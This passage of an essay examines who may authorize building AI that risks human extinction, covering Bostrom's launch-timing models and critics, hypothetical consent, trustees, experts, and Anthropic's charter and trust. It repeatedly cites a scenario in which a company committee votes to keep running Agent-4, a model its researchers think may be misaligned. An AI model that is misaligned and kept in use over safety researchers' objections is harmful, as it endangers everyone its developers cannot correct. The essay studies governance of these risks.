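| 40 | 50% | 97.1% |
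| 70 | 12.5% | 95% |

Even the smallest of these numbers is far above the 1% risk that the consent argument treats as grave. They come from counting only the average years of life. By that measure, someone with 40 years left would break even on a coin toss that either doubles her remaining life or kills her immediately, but few people would take that bet.

The highest risk worth taking also depends on who gets the medicine, which an average for humanity doesn't show. If a woman in a poor country never gets it, her M is the same as her L, and the highest risk worth taking for her is zero.

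When M is 80, a risk of 30% is good for the person with 10 years left and bad for the person with 70. Frick calls such cases competitive at the ex ante stage, and the strongest claim should win. Building the system adds 46 years to the older person's average prospects and takes 14 from the younger one's, so the older person's claim is stronger. Their claims are equal at a risk of 50%, where the older person gains 30 years and the younger one loses 30. On this reading, the theory would permit a company to build something with a 49% chance of killing everyone, even if every child alive objected. A contractualist can avoid that by giving a claim not to be killed more weight than a claim to be cured.

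### Launching now or waiting a year

Few people propose never building advanced AI, so the more practical choice is about timing. Suppose a company could launch now at risk p, or spend a year on safety and launch at a lower risk q. A person who has a chance d of dying during that year gets (1 − p) × M years on average from launching now and (1 − d) × (1 − q) × M from waiting. Waiting is better for her if

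p − q > d × (1 − q).

In words, the fall in risk has to exceed her chance of dying that year multiplied by the chance that the later launch succeeds.

Suppose the risk from launching an AI system would be 10% after a year's delay. Someone with an annual mortality of 0.1%, typical of young adults in rich countries, should wait if the year lowers the risk by more than 0.09 percentage points. Someone with an annual mortality of 5%, typical at around eighty, should wait only if it lowers the risk by more than 4.5 points. If a year of safety work would cut the risk from 12% to 10%, the younger person is better off waiting and the older one is better off with an immediate launch. Neither is mistaken, and no further facts about the AI system would make them agree.

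The rule leaves out the extra year of ordinary life people get while they wait. That hardly matters if success brings 1,400 years, but if it brings 80, the extra year is worth a little over one percentage point in favour of waiting. The rule also leaves out the danger people may face during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a company that has already built a dangerous system, so people stay exposed to it throughout a pause. A month's delay is then worthwhile only if it removes more danger from later development than the existing system adds during that month.

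More seriously, the model assumes that people care only about how long they themselves will live. A grandmother might want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, and a young man might want to hurry for his father's. Many people also care whether humanity continues at all, but the formula leaves out future generations. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, but found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. An ageing executive who judges by his own interests will therefore tend to overestimate the risk that everyone else would accept.

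### Bostrom's case for risky surgery

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), by the philosopher who did much to make extinction from AI a respectable subject. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI companies often make. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine improves enormously.

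He takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives the figure of 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately gives people a higher life expectancy than never launching it if the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

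Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls over time and looks for the launch date that gives people the most years of life on average. The table shows some of his results. A 10% fall means that each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | wait 14.3 years |
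| 10% | launch now | wait 8.1 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | wait 6.8 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | wait 8.2 months | wait 1.3 years | wait 1.7 years | wait 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting mostly wastes lives if the work achieves almost nothing, and little waiting is needed if it progresses very quickly.

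Underneath, this is the one-year rule again, with time running continuously. If m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before launch, m<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch and r the rate at which the risk falls, the best moment to launch is when the risk has dropped to

(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r).

With a 10% yearly fall, that comes to 18.6%, which means it would be best for people now alive to launch a system with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing them all.

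This result depends heavily on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that 40 remaining years of life mean a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. At that rate about 205 million people would die next year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the population. Deaths are concentrated in old age, so the average person loses less than a third as much from a short delay as he assumes. Putting 0.76% into his formula lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6% and lengthens the wait from eight months to about eleven years. The correct wait would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. But the case for hurrying still looks much weaker, even for someone who accepts all his other assumptions.

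In his more elaborate models, valuing future years less, at a discount rate of 3%, lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years. Assuming life after AI is twice as good shortens it again. He also accounts for people valuing their first extra decade more than their hundredth, using a mild degree of risk aversion from health economics. On its own, that adjustment would lower the 97% limit only to about 93%, so it can't explain why most people would recoil from such a gamble.

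In another model he separates the time it takes to develop AGI from a pause before its full deployment. He suggests that researchers would learn fastest once they had the actual system to study. The best pause then begins when the system exists and often lasts from a few months to a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people can also run safety tests, they should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

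Bostrom agrees that the best launch date differs between people, and that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier one than those who are comfortable and secure. He also argues that the date should move earlier still if society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do. This assumes, as his models do, that the cure would reach the worst off.

He insists that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because badly designed pauses could backfire and many other things matter. Some readers took away a simpler message. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, headed his summary in the newsletter *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

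### What the critics said

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He also doubts that people want what the models assume. If you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, he suggests, they would ask what you have been smoking rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Häggström cites no survey, but he needs only to show that nobody has established that people would accept such a risk.

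Häggström calls it paternalism to reply that people are confused and would want the extra centuries on reflection, and he rejects that reply when the risk is a 95% chance of everyone's death. The reply also changes the argument from what people would say if asked to what they would say once they agreed with the questioner.

In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made the related point that in real surgery the patient decides, whereas in the paper a social planner works out the best date and the patient's preferences aren't considered. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably does get the final decision, and that his analysis could help inform it. He was comparing the consequences of different choices without saying who should make them. This defence is fair, but it means an executive can't use the paper as permission.

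Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected to the focus on people now alive. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom said he did not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it worth working out what one part of a more complicated ethics implies. He pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. Habryka accepted that people care less about the future than the present, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

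Even a little concern for future generations makes the recommended wait before launch much longer. One reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live another 1,008 years on average, down from 1,120. Under this assumption, every combination in the original table called for a wait of at least four years.

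Another reader compared two offers. In the first, AI has a 97% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, it is certain to kill a random 97% of people, and the rest live for 1,400 years. Each person's prospects are the same in both, so a test based only on those prospects can't distinguish them. Most people would be horrified by the second offer, and the first is arguably worse, since it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, which doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable, and that the second offer produces extremely unequal outcomes. Both points are right, but they imply that a gamble can be in everyone's interest beforehand and still be wrong.

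### Whether a hypothetical yes binds anyone

Even if almost everyone would accept the gamble, Ronald Dworkin's objection to Rawls would still apply. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagines that on Monday he would have sold a painting for $100, not knowing its value. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

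Dworkin thought imaginary agreements could draw attention to reasons why an arrangement is fair, but then those reasons support the arrangement and the agreement adds nothing. If a gamble on AI is good for everyone, that is a reason to think taking it would be correct. It doesn't show that OpenBrain's committee has the right to take it on everyone's behalf, just as a good price doesn't entitle a stranger to sell your house.

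Yet the unconscious patient's hypothetical consent does seem to matter. David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, explains this by separating two things that people value about running their own lives. Sovereignty is having the final say, and non-alienation is living in a way that fits your deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can't replace an actual say, but it can matter for non-alienation. The Jehovah's Witness can't exercise his sovereignty while he is unconscious, but the surgeon can still treat him in a way that he would recognise as respecting his faith.

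Enoch's distinction supports relying on hypothetical consent in the hospital, but it gives an AI company much less support. Non-alienation depends on each person's own commitments, and these differ. Some people would give almost anything to live another thousand years. Others belong to traditions that regard the pursuit of immortality as hubris, and a world remade by superintelligence might repel them even if it went well. No single hypothetical answer can fit both groups. Most adults can also be asked, unlike an unconscious patient, so guessing their answer denies them a say they could have had.

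Guesses about what other people would accept are also unreliable. Bostrom cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, most of whom would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for them if they were incapacitated consistently expected them to give up more. If people who know a patient can get this wrong, an executive is unlikely to guess correctly for strangers on another continent.

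People who can be asked to accept a risk should be asked. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing you and two members of your family. You would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Häggström doesn't want everyone to have a veto over superintelligence, but he asks for consent from at least "a solid majority of the world's population". A majority can't consent for the people it outvotes, but a fair vote could authorize the decision, and a guess about people's preferences can't.

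Asking people takes time, and the delay model gives a rough estimate of how many would die while we waited. Over three months, the average person has about a 0.19% chance of dying, and an eighty-year-old about 1.25%. The delay would cause over 15 million deaths worldwide if we assume, very generously, that AI would have prevented every death from its first day. On the same assumption, the delay would be worth it for the average person if three months of safety work lowered the risk from AI by about 0.2 percentage points. A company whose system might kill everyone has a much weaker excuse for not waiting to ask than a surgeon whose unconscious patient is bleeding, unless a rival is about to launch something worse. Children and people too ill to answer are still like that patient, and someone else will have to judge what they would want.

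## Trustees and experts who act for others without being chosen

Parents decide for small children, and doctors for unconscious patients, without being elected. Political theorists call a representative a trustee if they follow their own judgement of other people's interests rather than those people's instructions. AI executives could claim to be trustees for humanity on the grounds that they understand the danger better than most people and are deciding in everyone's interest. They would not then have to show that the public had accepted a risk, or would accept it if asked.

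### Burke in Bristol

The best-known defence of trustees comes from Edmund Burke, whom the voters of Bristol elected to the British Parliament in November 1774. The city's other new member had promised to obey the voters' instructions, but Burke refused. In *Mr. Edmund Burke’s Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he promised to put their interests before his own but would not sacrifice "his mature judgment, his enlightened conscience" to them. He argued that Parliament met to work out what was good for the whole country, and that it made no sense for people 300 miles away to settle a question before anyone had debated it.

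The members of OpenBrain's committee could say much the same, since they have read the researchers' memo and heard both sides. But Burke was speaking to people who had just elected him and could later replace him. By 1780 he had angered Bristol's merchants by supporting freer trade with Ireland. An editor's note to Burke's speech suggests that he may well have been right on the issues, but that he withdrew from the poll because he clearly could not win again. A patron then gave him a safe seat elsewhere, so losing Bristol's support did not remove him from Parliament.

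In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin distinguishes being authorized to represent people from acting in their interest in a way that responds to them. Burke had both, the first through his election. A member who sells his vote is authorized but isn't acting for his voters, while a stranger who quietly pays your parking fine acts in your interest without your authorization.

Pitkin's standard for acting on behalf of others requires more than good intentions. She assumes that the people represented can judge for themselves, and holds that a representative who keeps going against their wishes owes them an explanation in terms of their own interests. Parents are therefore a poor model for AI executives, because most of the people the executives endanger are adults with opinions of their own.

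Pitkin also thought that a representative's freedom should depend on the kind of question. There seems little point in consulting voters if an expert can find the right answer, but it is arrogant not to consult them if the answer depends on their basic commitments. A decision to deploy a dangerous AI system involves both kinds of question.

### Representatives whom nobody elected

In *Rethinking Representation* (2003), Jane Mansbridge described "surrogate" representation, in which legislators act for people outside their districts, who cannot vote for them. The Massachusetts congressman Barney Frank, for example, spoke for gay Americans across the country. She also described "gyroscopic" representatives, who follow their own convictions and whom voters choose for that reason.

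An executive who promises to act on principle is closer to what Jane Mansbridge calls a surrogate representative, who acts for people who did not elect him, than to a gyroscopic one, whom voters choose for his principles. But he has far more power than a surrogate like Barney Frank, who was one of 435 members of the House and needed a majority to pass anything. Mansbridge judges surrogate representation by whether the legislature as a whole gives different interests their fair share of attention, and a company with one chief executive has no other representatives to provide that balance.

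Michael Saward argues in *The Representative Claim* (2010) that representation starts when someone claims to stand for a group, which can then accept or reject the claim, so no election is required. The singer Bono once said that he represented Africans who had no voice, admitted that they hadn't asked him to, and hoped they were glad. On Saward's view, even a claim like this can become legitimate if the people concerned accept it in an open society, where they can hear rival claims and object.

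Laura Montanaro argues in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Self-Appointed Representatives* (2012) that the people affected also need some way to authorize their representative and hold them to account, even without an election. They might do this by joining or leaving an organisation. She warns that an organisation may depend on the support of people other than those it affects, such as donors.

Acting for people who did not choose them is a serious problem for AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that by building AI carefully, Anthropic can make the whole industry safer than it would be if the company did not exist, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in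 that practice. This may well work, but it makes the company answer to talented engineers, and it gives no influence to people without such job offers, such as a farmer in Malawi.

Amodei could reply that he doesn't claim to represent anybody and is only trying to run a careful company, but he would then give up the authority that a trustee has. His power, unlike Bono's, also doesn't depend on anyone accepting a claim to represent people. Governments can stop listening to Bono if Africans disown him, but an AI executive disowned by humanity would still have the data centres.

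Another defence relies on fiduciary theory instead of representation. The legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent uses this theory to explain the authority of states. As Rost describes it, people don't need to have chosen their fiduciary, but the fiduciary must act in their interest and the arrangement must remain revocable. An executive might act in the public's interest, but the public has no way to revoke the arrangement. The public also can't dismiss the trustees of the legal trust that helps choose Anthropic's board.

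### The case for letting the experts decide

The argument from expertise is stronger than these comparisons make it look. A company's staff work with a new model months before anyone else and see the results of its safety tests first. A democracy can let badly informed people vote on taxes because it can recover from a foolish tax by electing someone else. Letting them vote on a system that could kill everyone may be too dangerous, because a mistake might be impossible to correct.

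Jason Brennan makes the general case for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that it would be wrong to enforce a jury's verdict if the jurors had ignored the evidence or convicted the defendant out of malice, because people have a right that others not use power over them incompetently or in bad faith. He thinks electorates often violate this right. One of his remedies is a council of knowledgeable citizens that could veto laws but not make them.

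Raz's account of authority also leaves room for experts. On his view, an authority helps people act on reasons they already have, and its authority can vary with the person and the subject. A government may have authority over most people about which drugs are safe, but not over an expert pharmacologist. Similarly, most of us would do better to accept a safety team's finding that a model can help someone make a biological weapon than to work it out ourselves.

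In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) accepts that a developer may notice jumps in a model's capabilities or signs of biological misuse that no customer could detect in time, and may therefore "deserve an emergency veto on catastrophic model deployment". Wang mostly argues that businesses, rather than AI developers, should have the final say over what AI does in their own operations, and promotes Wang's own system for giving them that say. The concession is more persuasive because it goes against this main argument.

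A veto is also the easiest power to justify on these grounds. A company may stop its own work without anyone's permission, so it only needs expertise to show that stopping is sensible. A chief executive who wants to deploy a dangerous system or end a pause needs more justification than that.

Even if knowledge did give people the right to decide, that right would probably not go to executives. In *AI 2027*, the safety researchers understand Agent-4 best and want to shelve it, but in one ending they lose the vote. Brennan's principle also rules out decisions made in bad faith. Courts dismiss jurors who have money at stake, however well they understand the evidence, and several of the committee's members have a similar conflict of interest because they could lose their companies.

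Insiders also know more partly because they tell outsiders so little. Wang cites an index of how much AI developers disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check its training processes as well as its finished models. If that works, the evaluators will have most of the evidence insiders have, without the same stake in the conclusion.

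### How likely it is and how much is too much

Robert Dahl considered a similar problem in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He thought Americans had in effect handed decisions about nuclear war to a small group he called guardians, after the philosopher-rulers in Plato's *Republic*. Nuclear strategy is so technical and dangerous that if guardianship were justified anywhere, it should have been justified there.

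Dahl argued that guardians, experts with final control over public decisions, would need more than technical knowledge. They would also need to understand what is good for people and have the virtue to pursue it over their own interests. A physicist can calculate how many people a warhead would kill but has no special skill in deciding whether threatening to kill them is acceptable. Rost also cites Dahl's empirical point that no identifiable group has ever shown the competence that guardianship requires. Dahl accepted that a public can delegate decisions to experts while keeping final control, but he objected to giving up that control.

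Plato compared the ruler to a ship's navigator, whose skill the quarrelling sailors fail to appreciate. The usual reply is that navigators don't choose the destination. A navigator can tell the passengers how likely a shortcut through a storm is to sink the ship, but not how much arriving sooner matters to them.

With AI, someone has to estimate how likely a system is to fail, and someone has to decide how likely a failure is acceptable. Suppose the committee thinks there is a probability P that Agent-4 is misaligned, and that running a misaligned system would be k times as bad as shelving a safe one. Shelving it is then the better choice if

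P > 1 / (1 + k).

Members who think a disaster would be three times as bad as a needless delay should stop when P is above 25%. Those who think it would be 99 times as bad should stop when P is above 1%. Given the same evidence and an agreed estimate of 10%, members with the first view would vote to continue and members with the second would vote to stop. The four members in the minority might be better or worse at computer science than the majority, but that wouldn't explain the split.

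The values in this calculation can differ enormously. Bostrom's basic model permits a launch at an 18.6% risk of killing everyone, whereas Kent's extension of British radiation rules permits about one chance in 10<sup>15</sup> a year, mainly because Bostrom weighs the risk against longer lives and those rules do not. Experience in training AI models doesn't help anyone choose between these approaches. The AI researchers in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues also wanted faster development than the voters did, so experts may not share the public's values even when they understand the facts better.

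The two questions are hard to separate entirely. When OpenBrain's executives call the evidence against Agent-4 inconclusive, they sound as if they are reporting a fact, but they have already decided how much evidence would make them stop. A safety team makes a similar choice when it sets the sensitivity of a test. A more sensitive test misses fewer real problems but gives more false alarms. The team has to choose some setting, but it can publish that setting and let someone with authority change it.

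Estlund's objection applies even if the experts also have good values. He calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that people have the right to rule because they know better, and in *Democratic Authority* (2008) he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people know more about politics than others. But reasonable people disagree about who these experts are, and he thinks nobody may rule others based on a qualification those others could reasonably dispute. Experts may still advise, warn and refuse to take part.

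In an emergency, we let someone take charge without being chosen if they are the only competent person present and the aim is obvious. A drowning person might not care who put the lifeguard in charge. The aim is less obvious with AI, because some experts want to stop development and others want to beat China.

### What Amodei and Altman have said

The executives rarely claim a right to decide for humanity. In a television interview in November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that so few companies and people were making these decisions (Fortune, 2025). When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." Two months later, he named AI companies themselves as a source of risk because they control data centres and have daily contact with enormous numbers of users (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

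In autumn 2026 Amodei became more specific about who should have a say. He wrote in a September essay that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation. That month he told CBS that the industry had "lied to people" for too long about the risks, according to The News International's *Dario Amodei reveals who he would trust with control over AI* (2026). If so, people have had little chance to judge whether the industry was acting in their interests. When the interviewer asked whether he would hand over his company's technology, he said he worried that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He preferred joint governance by several elected governments, but wasn't sure about "handing over" and thought it would take years.

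Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought people should eventually pass authority to superintelligent AI. Amodei's most emphatic statement came on 25 November, when he rejected this idea and wrote that AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He argued that even if an autocracy made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. The same reasoning counts against rule by the people who build AI.

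The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) replied the next day in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, writing, "No one voted for this." Like Lazar and Pascal, Lovely argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build the technology at all. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it trains its Claude models on, but the company chose the question and could ignore the answers. Lovely also compares Amodei's timetable for joint governance, "the work of years", with his statement that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

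Lovely's point about the mismatch in timing is hard to answer, but the claim that Amodei would never accept a fully subordinate position to governments is less convincing. Amodei had already proposed a regulator, modelled on the one for American aviation, that could block or reverse the release of a model. On 30 November he outlined legislation that would add testing, risk assessments and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposed legislation got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. These proposals address how companies should build AI but not whether they should, so Lovely's main objection survives. But Congress wouldn't be limited to the options Amodei offers, and if it had the power to limit how fast AI may improve itself, it could also ban self-improvement entirely.

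Altman puts more emphasis on access. In October he said the world "should accept some bad things happening", such as scams and major hacks, in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). He would accept "bounded risks" and "risks that we understand", but not "the really catastrophic risk". In the same interview, he rejected the idea that the technology was so dangerous that a single San Francisco laboratory should hold it and hand out the benefits (Malmén, 2026, *Altman*).

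Austin answers that the vast majority of people would not accept this trade, but the polls don't quite establish that. They show majorities for safeguards and a pause, but they don't measure how many scams people would accept in exchange for new medicines, and people already accept many road deaths in exchange for cars. The objection that nobody gave Altman the right to make this choice is stronger, because it holds even if the trade is good.

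OpenAI still decides for itself whether a new system's risks are bounded, and so acceptable under Altman's rule, or catastrophic, and so unacceptable. Few people would disagree with the rule itself, and even the executives in *AI 2027* could have endorsed it just before the vote. Giving the public wide access doesn't solve this problem, because a billion people can decide how to use ChatGPT without having any say over what OpenAI trains next.

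In August, Altman voiced the same fear as his critics, that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. In September, he said he had expected Congress to create a "basic framework" after he testified there in 2023, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Congress's failure to act explains why executives are still making these decisions, but it doesn't give them the authority to do so, just as a vacancy on a court wouldn't allow the lawyers to appoint one of themselves as judge.

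### Presidents and other countries' citizens

Elected officials start with an advantage in legitimacy, since voters have authorized them and can vote them out. But hardly anyone chose a President for his views on AI training runs. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, but AI was a minor issue in that election. Still, voters elect people partly to deal with problems that nobody foresaw, and a President who refused to handle any crisis that hadn't come up in the campaign could not do the job. This fits Burke's view that representatives should use their own judgment.

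A general mandate has limits, though. A constitution and statutes define the office's powers, and an official who exceeds them can't cite the election as authority for doing so. Austin describes how Trump appointed Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, to a new task force that manages the government's relations with AI companies, while Ferguson's agency was investigating several of them. An official at the agency explained its attitude by saying, "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely." Congress created the agency to protect consumers and competition, and no voter or legislature had asked it to win a race to superintelligence.

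The larger difficulty concerns people in other countries. An AI system with a 1% chance of killing everyone would cause 82 million expected deaths, about 3.4 million of them American. Suppose launching it would also save four million lives, all American, through new medicines. A President who counted only Americans would launch it, for an expected net gain of about 600,000 American lives, even though the world as a whole would have an expected net loss of 78 million. Such a President could be honest, well informed and popular, and could be doing what American voters elected him to do.

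British ministers told the American colonists, who elected nobody to Parliament, that its members represented them "virtually". Burke thought that trustees could sometimes represent people who hadn't chosen them, if they shared the same interests and feelings. But in 1775 he ridiculed the idea that this worked across the Atlantic, and he later wrote that virtual representation could not last without some actual representation to support it. An American President can represent a woman in Lagos on survival, because they both want it, but they may disagree about how much danger is worth accepting to stay ahead of China.

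In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), Eyal Benvenisti suggests that governments may generally favour their own citizens but should at least take account of the foreigners their decisions affect, give them a hearing and explain the result. This would improve on the committee in *AI 2027*, but foreigners still couldn't refuse or remove the person who decides.

The joint governance that Amodei suggested to CBS would go further, because each elected government could answer to its own voters for its part in the decision. A coalition of the United States, India, Brazil, Japan and the European Union would represent well over two billion people. But by most counts, fewer than half of the world's people live in democracies. The rest would still depend on trustees they had not chosen and could not dismiss, and many of them cannot choose or dismiss their own governments either.

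## What corporate charters and benefit trusts can authorize

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written a duty to benefit humanity into their charters, which makes that commitment harder to break than an executive's promise. Each company also has a separate body that can remove directors, a trust at Anthropic and a charitable foundation at OpenAI. Leaders who appoint themselves humanity's trustees are better with these constraints than without them, but the constraints don't give them a right to decide for everyone else, because a charter can grant only certain kinds of power.

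A charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the document that creates a company. It states the company's purpose, sets up its shares and determines which shareholders elect the directors. It can also specify what directors must consider and give one shareholder more votes than another. It has this authority because directors and shareholders took up their roles under its terms, and it has no such authority over anyone outside the company.

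### The duty to balance

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a kind of for-profit company that Delaware has offered since 2013. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have to run it for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance that against the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects and the company's stated purpose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The filing gives Anthropic's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

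The difference between an ordinary corporation and a public benefit corporation matters most when a buyer offers a lot of money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that, according to Gadinis, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered whether he was a suitable owner.

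The duty leaves directors wide freedom. Delaware's statute assigns no weights to the different interests, and an informed director without a conflict of interest satisfies the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. Under the statute, owning the company's shares does not normally count as a conflict when directors balance these interests. A board could cite the public benefit to justify shelving a profitable model, or justify releasing it by citing new medicines or the danger of letting a careless rival get ahead. If OpenBrain were a public benefit corporation, both the six members in the majority and the four they outvoted could probably defend their votes in court.

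Very few people can sue a board for balancing badly. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a 2% stake was then worth about $19 billion. The duty became far easier to enforce in November, when Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), because plaintiffs then needed only $2 million worth, or about 24,100 shares at that price.

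The public can't sue to enforce directors' duty to balance interests. Directors must weigh the interests of people the company endangers, but under the statute they owe those people no duty on that account. This is understandable, because if an AI company owed an enforceable duty to everyone it affects, some people could sue it for moving too fast and patients could sue it for moving too slowly, and judges would end up running the company. But it means that only investors can enforce the duty, even though its purpose is to make directors consider other people's interests too.

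Shareholders can also end the duty. In Delaware, if the board proposes turning a public benefit corporation back into an ordinary company, a majority of the voting shares can approve the change unless the charter requires a larger vote.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's charter gives profits and votes to different people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of shares, two of which contain only one share each.

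| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
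| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote decides most shareholder resolutions and fills the three board seats that the trust does not. The founders' share keeps 50.1% of that vote however many new shares Anthropic issues, and the company warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders. The founders vote their share as a group, so for now any four of the seven can decide most shareholder votes. If four left the group, two of the remaining three could do the same. When no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share ceases to exist once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

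The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up in 2023, chooses the other four directors. It has places for five trustees, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The four trustees then were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. One of the four directors they choose needs further approval.

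Before appointing a new trustee, the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee. One of its members is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Nasdaq, where the shares are listed, normally requires such committees to be independent, but it exempts companies that a single shareholder controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over its board. The trust was meant to make the company more independent of its managers, but it has allowed one of them to sit on this committee.

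The trust's power is also indirect. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If Anthropic's executives wanted to keep using a system like Agent-4 and the company's safety researchers wanted to shelve it, the trustees couldn't order a halt. They could urge the directors to act and could replace the directors they had elected, and a new board majority could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That could work in a dispute that lasts months, but in *AI 2027* the committee votes in the same month that the public learns of the researchers' memo.

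The trustees would also have to learn of a decision in time to act on it. Their powers include advance notice of certain key actions by the board, according to the trust's own lawyers in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). But managers might start using a new model inside the company without asking the board.

The right to elect most of a company's directors gives a trust little power while the seats are empty. In early October, loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust had filled only three of its four seats. The board therefore had six members, and the charter at the time allowed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to break a tie. If the trust's three directors had voted to stop a deployment and the other three had voted to continue, he would have decided.

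### Who can overrule the trust

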